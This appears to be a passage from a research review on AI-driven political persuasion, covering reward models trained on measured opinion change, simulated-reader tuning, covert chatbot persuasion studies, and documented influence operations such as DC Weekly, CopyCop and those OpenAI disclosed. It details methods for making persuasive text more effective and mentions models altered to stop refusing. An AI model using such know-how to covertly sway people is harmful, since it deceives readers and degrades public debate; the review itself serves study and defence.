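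Preference pairs that train a model to write less propaganda would train it to write more if someone marked the propaganda as preferred. Jose and colleagues share their training data only on request, for research. By their measure, reversed training would add little to some models, since GPT-4o and Mistral already reached 99% when simply asked to write propaganda. It could matter more for an open model that refuses such requests.

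### A reward model trained on changed opinions

Jose and colleagues counted devices in texts without measuring anyone's opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that measured the opinions of 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average opinion and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

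The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. In later experiments, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies at each turn and the reward model chose one. The method is the same as choosing among twelve drafts, except that the scorer was trained on people's actual changes of opinion.

They also fine-tuned open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. The table shows how much each method changed the persuasive effect and the share of accurate claims.

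| Method | Persuasion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open models | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Imitation, open models | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
| Reward model, models from leading developers | +0.63 points | – |

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of the small Llama 3.1-8B from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with a modest budget could therefore run a system about as persuasive as a leading commercial model but without its safeguards.

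The gain for commercial models was −0.08 points in one experiment (not significant) and +0.80 in the next. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to choose from, which means a smaller spread in the formula. If the 12 candidates had been whole conversations, the gain of 2.32 points for open models would imply that spread times correlation was about 1.4. But the reward model chose a reply at every turn, so the figure for a single reply is probably lower.

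The reason imitation failed is less clear. One possibility is that some participants changed their opinions a lot because they were easy to persuade, so copying the model's side of those conversations would teach little. The reward model also learned from conversations that had failed to persuade.

### Information, framing and accuracy

The researchers randomly assigned the models different persuasion strategies. The most effective was to supply facts and evidence, which shifted opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the audience's own values, did worse than the plain instruction. So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing. Moral reframing is the strategy closest to emphasis framing, so its weaker result is some evidence against tuning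 texts by their frames, though the models may simply have carried out the strategy badly.

Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The reward model also led open models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation, but at 0.30 points each, these account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as which claims the reward model favoured or how the replies presented them.

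The newer of two GPT-4o versions made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information and 78% of the time otherwise. For GPT-4.5, the figures in one experiment were 56% and 70%. The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told Llama 3.1-405B to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it did not become more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of producing many claims quickly. A publisher that tuned its articles this way might unintentionally print more mistakes, and a framing detector would not catch them.

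The advantage of information also depends on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven models on two issues and found that an instruction to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive, made GPT much less persuasive and had mixed effects on Gemini. A strategy that works for one model may therefore need retesting on another.

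### Can a framing score stand in for persuasion?

To measure how well a framing detector's scores predict persuasion, researchers would have to score a set of texts, show them to randomly chosen readers and correlate the scores with the changes in opinion. None of these studies did this, but indirect evidence suggests that the correlation is low.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best argument for using a text score. The study compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders and found that the average number of checkable claims per conversation explained 89% of the differences in persuasive effect between groups. A program can count claims without asking readers, so at least one text score can predict persuasion. But the 89% describes averages over hundreds of conversations, and the groups ranged from crowd workers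 to unrestricted AI. Twelve drafts of one article will contain similar numbers of claims, so the count will be much less useful for choosing between them.

The evidence that frames and rhetorical devices affect persuasion is weaker than the evidence for claim counts. In the same experiments, the AI used fewer words of strong conviction than human persuaders and still persuaded more people. Human persuaders who said they had relied mainly on stories, shared values or listening did no better than those who had relied on facts. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) scored GPT-5's messages for appeals to logic, emotion and authority. Appeals to authority were associated with slightly less persuasion, and the other two had no clear effect. This analysis covered only 32 conversations, but appeals to authority were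 also associated with less persuasion in 750 older debates with the same labels.

A detector also gives each text a single score, but readers can respond to the same frame in opposite ways. If a security frame moved half the readers three points towards a policy and the other half three points away from it, its average effect would be zero, even if the detector identified the frame accurately. Rewriting the MSNBC headlines raised conservatives' trust in them noticeably and liberals' trust only slightly. To predict persuasion well, a score would have to take the audience into account.

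People aren't obviously better scorers. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, from Stanford's sociology department, describes experiments in which people chose from sets of policy messages drafted by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. They may have had little skill at choosing, since even professionals find it hard to predict which messages will persuade. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that, in a study of 172 campaign messages, people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups predicted the effects no better than the public did.

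Asking readers how convincing they find a text is easier than measuring whether it changes their opinions, but *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such ratings may overstate a message's real effect. A publisher that tuned its text on them could end up with articles that sound persuasive but change few readers' opinions.

This indirect evidence fits a correlation nearer 0.1 than 0.5, in which case a framing detector would add about a third of a point in the example with 12 drafts. An experiment could overturn that judgement. A score trained on measured opinions should do better, but building the one in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* took tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants.

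### Simulated readers

A much cheaper option is to have a language model play the readers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences in sales, elections and social media. For each product, candidate or news story, the Qwen or Llama model wrote competing messages. GPT-4o mini then played 20 people with different biographies, who said which message they preferred and why. The Qwen or Llama model learned from the winning messages and, in the version shown below, from the audience's comments.

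The win rate is how often simulated people preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's, so 50% means no improvement. GPT-4o checked the messages for misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Task and model | Win rate | False or misleading messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
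| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Training made the messages slightly more popular and, in five of the six cases, less truthful. In one post based on a news article, the trained model inflated the number of deaths. Populist rhetoric in campaign messages rose from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. The paper's headline figures are relative changes, which make the effects look larger. For example, the "188.6% more disinformation" on social media is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's disinformation fell on the same task.

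El and Zou also tested the sales messages on real people, who chose the trained Llama's product description over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the 55.9% rate among simulated customers. This is the best evidence that tuning against simulated readers can work on real ones, but it covers one model and one task. People also saw the two descriptions side by side, which is not how they read news. El and Zou did not test the campaign messages or social media posts on people.

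Other studies suggest that a simulated audience's reaction depends heavily on which model plays it. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model to persuade a larger Llama model. Training raised its average gain over three rounds of messages from 0.21 to 0.38 points on a seven-point opinion scale. The untrained model moved a Mistral model by 1.34 points, far more than the trained model moved the Llama reader. Training also improved results against Mistral and, slightly, against a Qwen model, so the improvement was not specific to the Llama reader. Nobody measured whether the trained model changed people's opinions.

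The most direct test of simulated readers gave less encouraging results. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 391 people in Britain read Reddit comments on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. The participants gave their opinions before and after reading, and ranked each topic's three comments by how convincing they were. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then simulated each participant from their demographic details, personality traits and initial opinion.

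Five of the six models showed no significant bias in the direction of the final opinions. But their rankings of the comments were unrelated to the participants' rankings, with rank correlations between −0.04 and 0.02. The formula for choosing among drafts gives no gain when the correlation is zero, however many drafts the model writes.

The result may slightly understate the models' ability, because the participants also disagreed with each other about which comments were convincing. No scorer could predict every individual's ranking, and a model that failed to do so could still predict which comment would do best on average. However, the models tended to rank the same comments highly whichever person they were simulating, so a publisher that tuned text against a simulated audience would mostly learn what the model ranks highly. The simulated participants also changed their opinions more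 often than the real ones, though usually by less, which would make weak messages look effective.

Moore and colleagues found a similar problem in conversations. Their ordinary simulated reader, a language model told to play a person, responded too readily to a naive persuader. They built another that tracks its beliefs in a network of related claims and updates them after each message. A language model judge scored how human-like each one's behaviour was out of 100, giving the new simulator 81, real participants 80 and the ordinary simulator 65. Switching simulators also changed which of several leading models looked most persuasive, so a publisher could pick the wrong model as well as the wrong draft.

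*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a much more positive result. GPT-4 simulated Americans' responses to 70 survey experiments, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 actual effects. This can be consistent with the poor rankings of Reddit comments, because the experiments covered a wide variety of treatments, and it is easier to predict which of two very different treatments will have the larger effect than to rank similar messages.

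As a rough calculation, suppose GPT-4's predictions have a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects across all the experiments. If the effects of 12 drafts of one article vary only a quarter as much, errors of the same size would reduce the correlation to about 0.37. A simulated audience might therefore help a publisher choose between broad strategies but be much less useful for choosing the wording.

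A simulated reader's approval of a message doesn't demonstrate a change of attitude, as *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions. The paper tested whether models endorse real political messages that contain persuasion techniques. Telling a model to play a partisan made its endorsements more polarised, especially for messages that contain these techniques. A partisan simulated reader may just be approving of its own side.

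### How much AI persuasion changes opinions

Tuning matters more if persuasive text already has large effects, and in experiments it does. In their 2026 study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people on a text-chat platform. The AI models competed against several groups of people, all of whom could win cash prizes. The study measured effects as percentage-point changes in agreement, compared with a chat about a non-political subject.

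| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI's lead shrank after the debaters practised against it, but disappeared only when the AI had to write messages as short and as slow as theirs. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Matching the debaters' length and speed cut the AI's checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much it can say in the time available, which is less useful to a writer of news articles.

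AI also outperformed professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the change in opinion had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. If the gain from choosing a better draft faded at the same rate as the AI's effect, the 1.6 points in the example would shrink to about 0.2.

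A news article is less persuasive than a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, a 200-word message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 shifted opinion by about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted it by 3 to 4 points more. Even the 7-point shift was measured in people who were paid to read the message and gave their opinion soon afterwards.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for ordinary tasks. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The users knew they were in a study, but the chatbot didn't tell them it was trying to persuade them. At the end, a second group had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

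| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change on a three-question scale, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a monthly payment of $1,500 | 1 point | 21 points |

The stealth effect was barely significant on the three-question scale, and the one-point change in support could easily be zero. One reason is that the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to make the subject come up more.

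Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations for people whom the chatbot reached with its arguments, which is double the overall figure but still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one, and a passing remark probably persuades less than a sustained argument. People with more natural openings had more than twice as many of these conversations but did not change their views any more.

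The study also shows that a preference score can favor less persuasive text. Velez and colleagues had a model write openly persuasive replies to 437 messages that users had sent in the stealth conversations, then scored both sets of replies with a reward model trained to predict which replies people prefer. The stealth replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher, although open persuasion had a far larger effect on opinion. A company that chose replies by this score would therefore get replies that users like more but that persuade fewer of them.

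Even users of the stealth version were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

Unlike this chatbot, a news outlet doesn't have to wait for an opening to bring up politics, because its readers choose to open political stories. The one-point result may therefore underestimate what a slanted outlet could achieve over many months. But people who regularly read political news often have firm opinions already, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on issues more polarised than basic income.

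## What influence operations and governments have done

Experiments show that tuning text on people's measured opinions can make it more persuasive. The evidence on whether covert campaigns do this comes from the texts their operators published, leaked company documents, and the requests operators typed into commercial chatbots.

An influence operation can use a language model to monitor what people are saying, to write slanted text, or to adjust its writing based on measured results, such as how many shares each post received. There is strong evidence that operations use models for writing. The evidence on monitoring is mostly plans and operators' own accounts, and there is very little evidence that operations use models to adjust their writing based on results.

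### DC Weekly before and after AI

In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University exposed DC Weekly as part of a Russian influence operation. The site posed as an American news outlet and used invented journalists. It published more than a dozen fictional stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated its claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Most of its other articles were ordinary news taken from elsewhere, which made the site look real.

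Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the operators copied stories almost word for word, mainly from the Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that, they used an OpenAI model to rewrite stories, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the model's notes to its users sometimes ended up in the published articles.

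After the switch, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day. The researchers used the busier part of the earlier period as the baseline, because output had dropped in the two months before the switch. The site's articles also mentioned guns and crime more often. A classifier scored each article from 0 to 1 for whether it mentioned each subject. The average score rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October for guns, and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime. Both increases remained after the researchers adjusted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

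The researchers also report that topic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45, but that measures the mix of subjects within an average article, not the range the site covers. Better evidence of broader coverage is that the operators could now draw on mainstream outlets and have the model add the slant.

The researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles' main claims. The earlier, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. The model therefore seems to have increased output without making the articles more persuasive. Roughly matching the copied articles is still useful to a propagandist, because they came from established partisan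 outlets.

### The French CopyCop articles

Storm-1516 is a pro-Russian operation that spreads invented or reframed news, largely through the CopyCop network of imitation news sites. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, and Insikt Group, the research division of the security company Recorded Future, published details of the network in 2025. Some of its sites impersonated newspapers such as *Le Monde* and *Ouest-France*.

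Icard and colleagues collected 2,646 French-language articles published between December 2024 and December 2025 on 84 of the sites. They compared these with 2,385 articles on similar subjects from 12 French news sources. The press group that publishes *Ouest-France* supplied the comparison articles, and several of the researchers work there.

| Measure | French press | CopyCop |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences with a quotation | 0.32 | 0.11 |
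| Objectivity score | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Subjectivity score | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Articles sharing over half their sentences with another article | 2.5% | nearly 10% |

A press article of typical length has about six quoted sentences out of 18, compared with one or two out of 14 at CopyCop. The objectivity score compares names and other factual details with subjective words. CopyCop scored lower on 19 of 20 topics, but the score doesn't depend on whether the details are true, so an invented story full of names could score well.

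The CopyCop articles were also more negative, according to three language models and a dictionary of emotional words. One of the models rated the articles as increasingly negative towards the end. An article about thefts of expensive bicycles, for example, concluded that the French government had ignored the problem and made a critical economic situation worse.

The researchers then used a Qwen model to search for traces of the instructions given to the writing model. They found them in 238 articles, about 9% of the collection, across 50 of the 84 sites. In 115 articles, the writing model commented on its task, for example by noting that the original story did not mention President Macron. In 81, most of them on one site, it presented itself as an expert, usually with decades of experience.

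The other 42 contained stray English, which is weaker evidence because blogging software also inserts some English by default, such as the invitation to subscribe by email in one of the examples. Nobody checked the Qwen model's findings against human labels, so all these counts are approximate.

The most revealing trace is a checklist at the end of an article about Jeffrey Epstein, where the model listed how it had followed ten editorial instructions. The instructions were to rewrite an existing article in French, remove references to other media, condemn the French and Ukrainian leadership and portray Vladimir Putin favourably. According to the checklist, an instruction about France's economic problems didn't apply because the source article never mentioned them, but the model added some economic criticism anyway.

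Icard and colleagues conclude that the operators applied a fixed specification across the whole collection. This is plausible, but the full checklist appears in only one article. Their other evidence is the model's 115 comments and the match between the instructions and measurements of the articles. For instance, an instruction to leave out other media should reduce quotations. But propaganda written without this specification can also be poorly sourced. In a set of propagandist articles that VIGINUM identified in 2023, annotators found adequate sources in only 35 of 100, compared with 80% of mainstream articles.

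Language models tend to make fewer changes when they rewrite machine-written text than when they rewrite human text. Icard and colleagues used this tendency to find out which model wrote the articles. Insikt Group had named three models from Meta's Llama 3 family as likely candidates, two of which third parties had altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Icard and colleagues had these three and four other models rewrite both collections.

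All three Llama models changed the CopyCop articles less than the press articles, as expected if one of them wrote the CopyCop articles. But Mistral and Zephyr, which is based on Mistral, did the same, and the gap was largest for Mistral. Gemma changed the CopyCop articles more than the press articles, and Qwen showed no significant difference. The test therefore supports Insikt Group's conclusion but does not rule out Mistral, and it could not have identified a model outside the seven.

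The CopyCop study is the clearest public evidence of a campaign using models to write slanted news in bulk. It contains no sign that the campaign changed its wording according to how readers responded. Applying a fixed specification to every article would be almost the opposite of that.

### What OpenAI found its users doing

OpenAI can see what operators ask ChatGPT to do, but not what they do with other models. Outside researchers can only infer the ChatGPT requests from published articles.

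OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts that the company banned and that probably originated in China. OpenAI believes the operators of one group, which it named "Data Center Bandwagon", worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. They posed as Americans and generated short comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. The comments appeared on X beside links to genuine news stories about power prices.

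This is emphasis framing, and it needed little falsehood. The news stories were real, and many Americans have the same concern. The operators deceived readers about who was speaking, which a detector that analyses only the text would miss. They also used ChatGPT for office work, such as formatting lists of usernames, writing code to automate logins and polishing work reports.

OpenAI named the other group "Tech and Tariffs". Its operators asked for comments and cartoons criticising American tariffs, and specified that the cartoons show President Trump but not Xi Jinping. They also asked for large batches of short, colloquial comments on other subjects, some of which repeated antisemitic tropes. Accounts on X that interacted with this group falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

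Neither campaign attracted much genuine engagement. OpenAI was one of the targets and has a commercial interest in the data centre debate, so its account of the operators' motives deserves more caution than its description of what they asked for.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a Russian and an Iranian operation in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The Russian one worked in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes how it set up a fake research centre that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region. The centre hired local people, who produced much of its research and apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents and write scripts for audio clips. At least some of the resulting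 falsehoods spread widely enough that fact-checkers and officials responded.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles in roughly a dozen publications, one of which had almost two million followers on Facebook. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and help write the pitches and internal reports. They also used it to produce batches of comments in English and Persian, which drew few views or replies.

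OpenAI's investigators concluded that placing stories in established outlets reached more people than running fake accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Earlier disclosures show a similar pattern:

- OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) describes Chinese operators who placed Spanish-language articles criticising the United States on Latin American news sites. At least one of the articles was marked as sponsored.
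- OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers "No Bell", a probably Russian operation whose articles appeared on African news sites under the name of an academic who doesn't seem to exist. The same report covers "Fish Food", which supplied posts to the pro-Russian Rybar network.
- OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers "Stop News", a Russian operation that made videos with an AI-generated newsreader.
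- OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute. Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked on its website, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

OpenAI rates such operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (one platform, no spread) to 6.

| Operation | Origin | Where the material appeared | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
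| Sponsored Discontent | China | Latin American news sites, X | 4 |
| No Bell | Russia | African news sites, Facebook | Low 4 |
| Fish Food | Russia | X and Telegram | High 3 |
| Burke Institute | Russia | Its own website, Telegram and other platforms | Low 3 |
| Stop News | Russia | Imitation news sites, YouTube, TikTok | 2 |
| Tech and Tariffs | China | X | 1 |

A rating of 4 means that a story reached mainstream media, not that many people read or believed it. Ratings can also be wrong at first. OpenAI gave Stop News a 3 because British websites seemed to be its partners, then lowered the rating after other researchers showed that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add their content without the site owners' knowledge.

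Better distribution doesn't depend on AI. People were planting articles under false names long before language models existed, and OpenAI said its October cases closely resembled influence operations from before AI. The three countries named in that report and the June one aren't the only ones running disguised news sites. Lawfare lists seven confirmed sites linked to the Pentagon, including one in Arabic about Iran and Gaza and one for Latin America that focused on China. Lawfare's descriptions of the sites' languages and subjects don't establish that they use AI.

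### Monitoring the public and critics

The most detailed documents about monitoring come from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded in 2010 by a research institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University found 399 pages of its internal papers, and The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) first reported on them. According to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), the company sells the GoPro Intelligent Propaganda System and has collected a large database for operations aimed at Taiwan.

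The Record reported that GoLaxy also compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and about 2,000 other American public figures. An operator could use a profile to tailor a message to one person, but the profiles aren't evidence that anyone sent such messages.

Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) concludes that GoLaxy "apparently deployed" AI-driven campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Defense One (2025) reports that the company's internal papers indicate it has worked with senior Chinese intelligence, party and military bodies, but that nobody has publicly confirmed that the government controls it directly. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) reports that the company denies any affiliation with a government agency. The internal papers are better evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to offer than of how well its services worked.

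OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts that wrote sales pitches for a tool to monitor posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms. One stated purpose was finding calls for protests abroad about human rights in China and passing them to the Chinese authorities. An operator used ChatGPT to correct the tool's code but not to run the tool, which mostly relied on Llama 3.1-8B, a model small enough to run locally. Banning the account would therefore not have disabled the tool.

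In October 2025 OpenAI reported that another user had asked for project plans for a "probe" to scan six social networks for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. OpenAI could not verify whether any Chinese government body had used the probe. Someone in the Tech and Tariffs group asked ChatGPT to design a system to collect "harmful" posts by selected people and send alerts. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it.

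The strongest of OpenAI's cases involves a user linked to Chinese law enforcement, who asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The February 2026 report describes claims that 300 operators in one province used AI to monitor and profile targets, translate, write posts and keep records. They mostly used models they ran themselves, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. The operators may have exaggerated to impress their superiors, but some claims matched posts OpenAI found online.

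The same user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

Some of these operations tried to silence people. The user claimed that operators had provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X, then filed thousands of complaints about his replies to trigger the platform's automated enforcement. X had restricted his account by late November 2025, but OpenAI couldn't confirm why.

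Operators have also put pressure on the press. After *Rolling Stone* in Argentina published an article about an alleged Russian cult leader, accounts in another operation posted AI-generated comments accusing the magazine of bad journalism, including under its posts about music. Some cited a rebuttal that a member of the operation had edited with ChatGPT.

### Feeding results back into the writing

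The table shows which of the three activities the public evidence supports in each of the main cases. A dash means no clear evidence.

| Operation | Monitoring | Writing | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC Weekly | – | Yes, from published articles | Scores for source stories, but not for readers' reactions |
| CopyCop in France | – | Yes, from published articles | – |
| GoLaxy | Yes, from company papers | Probably, from company papers | Unclear |
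| Cyber special operations | Yes, from operators' reports | Yes, from operators' reports | Counted shares, use unknown |
| Data Center Bandwagon | – | Yes, from matching posts | Planned |
| Tech and Tariffs | Asked for a design | Yes, from matching posts | – |
| Burke Institute | Summaries of its own channels | Yes, from matching posts | Possible |
| Russian research centre | Research by local staff | Forged documents and scripts | Reports to superiors |
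| Iranian journalists | – | Yes, from published articles | Internal reports |

DC Weekly came closest to using a detector's scores. The model rated news stories for importance, and the operators presumably used the scores to choose which ones to rewrite. One Fox News article about alleged abuses at the American tax agency scored 75. Choosing stories this way resembles picking the best of several drafts, except that the selection happens before the rewriting. The scores were the model's estimates of importance and used no data on how DC Weekly's readers had reacted.

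The clearest plan for using feedback is in a work report that the Data Center Bandwagon operators uploaded to ChatGPT. They proposed combining ordinary posts with Facebook advertisements and repeatedly testing topics, formats and audiences. The plan is plausible because commercial advertisers routinely do the same, but OpenAI doesn't report any results from it.

Requests for advice on reaching more people are more common. Chinese-linked users asked ChatGPT how to schedule and distribute posts for the most engagement, according to The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025). One operator behind the Burke Institute repeatedly asked for summaries of what its Telegram channels had been doing. The operator may have wanted to learn which posts worked, or may just have needed material for a report to a manager.

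Even an operation that wanted to learn from its results would often get too little engagement to do so. The Chinese user reported more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments. The videos attacking Takaichi that OpenAI found on YouTube had at most four views each when it checked, too few to show that one wording worked better than another.

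Where posts do reach an audience, the number of views can be misleading. A Fish Food operator had ChatGPT write seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and was posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and was posted by an account with 827. The first had more than 2,600 times as many views as the second, but less than four times as many per follower. An operator who used raw views to improve the writing would therefore mostly learn which account to post from.

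## Safeguards, release decisions and law

CopyCop and DC Weekly published thousands of slanted articles, and there is no public evidence that either operation used a framing detector to improve its writing. This matters to researchers deciding what to publish because the usual test is marginal risk, meaning the extra harm someone could do with a published tool that they couldn't already do without it.

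### The marginal-risk argument

The case for low marginal risk starts with the abilities of general models, some of which already write propaganda when asked, as Jose and colleagues found. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) had three older models (Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo) reply to posts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Crowd workers compared these replies with human comments that had changed the poster's view. In 83% of cases, they thought the model's reply was more likely to do so. The workers were guessing what would persuade someone else, which is weaker evidence than a measured change of opinion, but nobody had tuned these models to persuade.

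Writing ability also rarely limits an influence operation. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI, quoted by Michigan Public (2024), said that AI helps operators write more and translate better, but doesn't solve their main problem, which is reaching people in a way that seems credible.

Releasing detection tools may raise marginal risk by saving work for people who write manipulative news. A detector's scores can replace some of the work of testing drafts, and its labels show authors which phrases it flags. Someone can use labelled articles to train a model to produce slant as easily as to avoid it, and published prompts save them the work of refining their own. Rewriting a text also tends to lower the scores that content classifiers give it, so a public detector will probably work worst on the authors who most want to avoid it.

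Both arguments are sound, and which one matters more depends on what the researchers publish. A framing detector is of little help to someone trying to change minds, though it is more useful for keeping a consistent slant. But publishing a reward model trained on measured opinions, like the one in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, would give people a tool that few of them could afford to build.

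### A system tuned on simulated readers

Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues (2026) faced this decision with the system in *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement*, which tunes persuasive text. It writes counter-narratives, short replies to hateful or misleading claims, in this case pro-Russian claims about the war in Ukraine.

The researchers had a Llama model write 390 replies to three such claims, one per claim for each combination of 13 rhetorical techniques and 10 writing styles. Five political science students compared pairs of replies and judged which was more convincing, more emotional and more likely to be shared. The best combination for each goal became the starting point for the next stage.

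In that stage, 18 simulated readers scored each new draft from 0 to 100 and listed its good and bad points. Each reader was a language model imitating a real pro-Russian account on X. Another model used the comments to revise the writing instructions, and the cycle ran for up to 25 rounds. The researchers did this for each combination of 20 claims and three goals, which gave 60 sets of refined instructions.

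The human checks give modest support for the simulated scores. Two of the students first compared replies from different rounds. Their choices matched the scores only for persuasiveness, and only when the scores were far apart. Many replies also had bad grammar or confused metaphors, so the researchers added guidance on natural writing to the refined instructions. In a second check, the same two students agreed with the refinement in 81 to 84% of comparisons between a refined and an unrefined reply. But the unrefined replies were written without the new guidance, so better grammar could explain much of that preference.

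In a final test, the simulated readers rated the pro-Russian claims themselves, either alone or alongside a reply.

| Rating of the claim (0 to 100) | No reply | Reply from an untuned model | Reply from the refined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness | 91 | 57 | 50 |
| Emotional engagement | 88 | 56 | 33 |
| Shareability | 88 | 59 | 39 |

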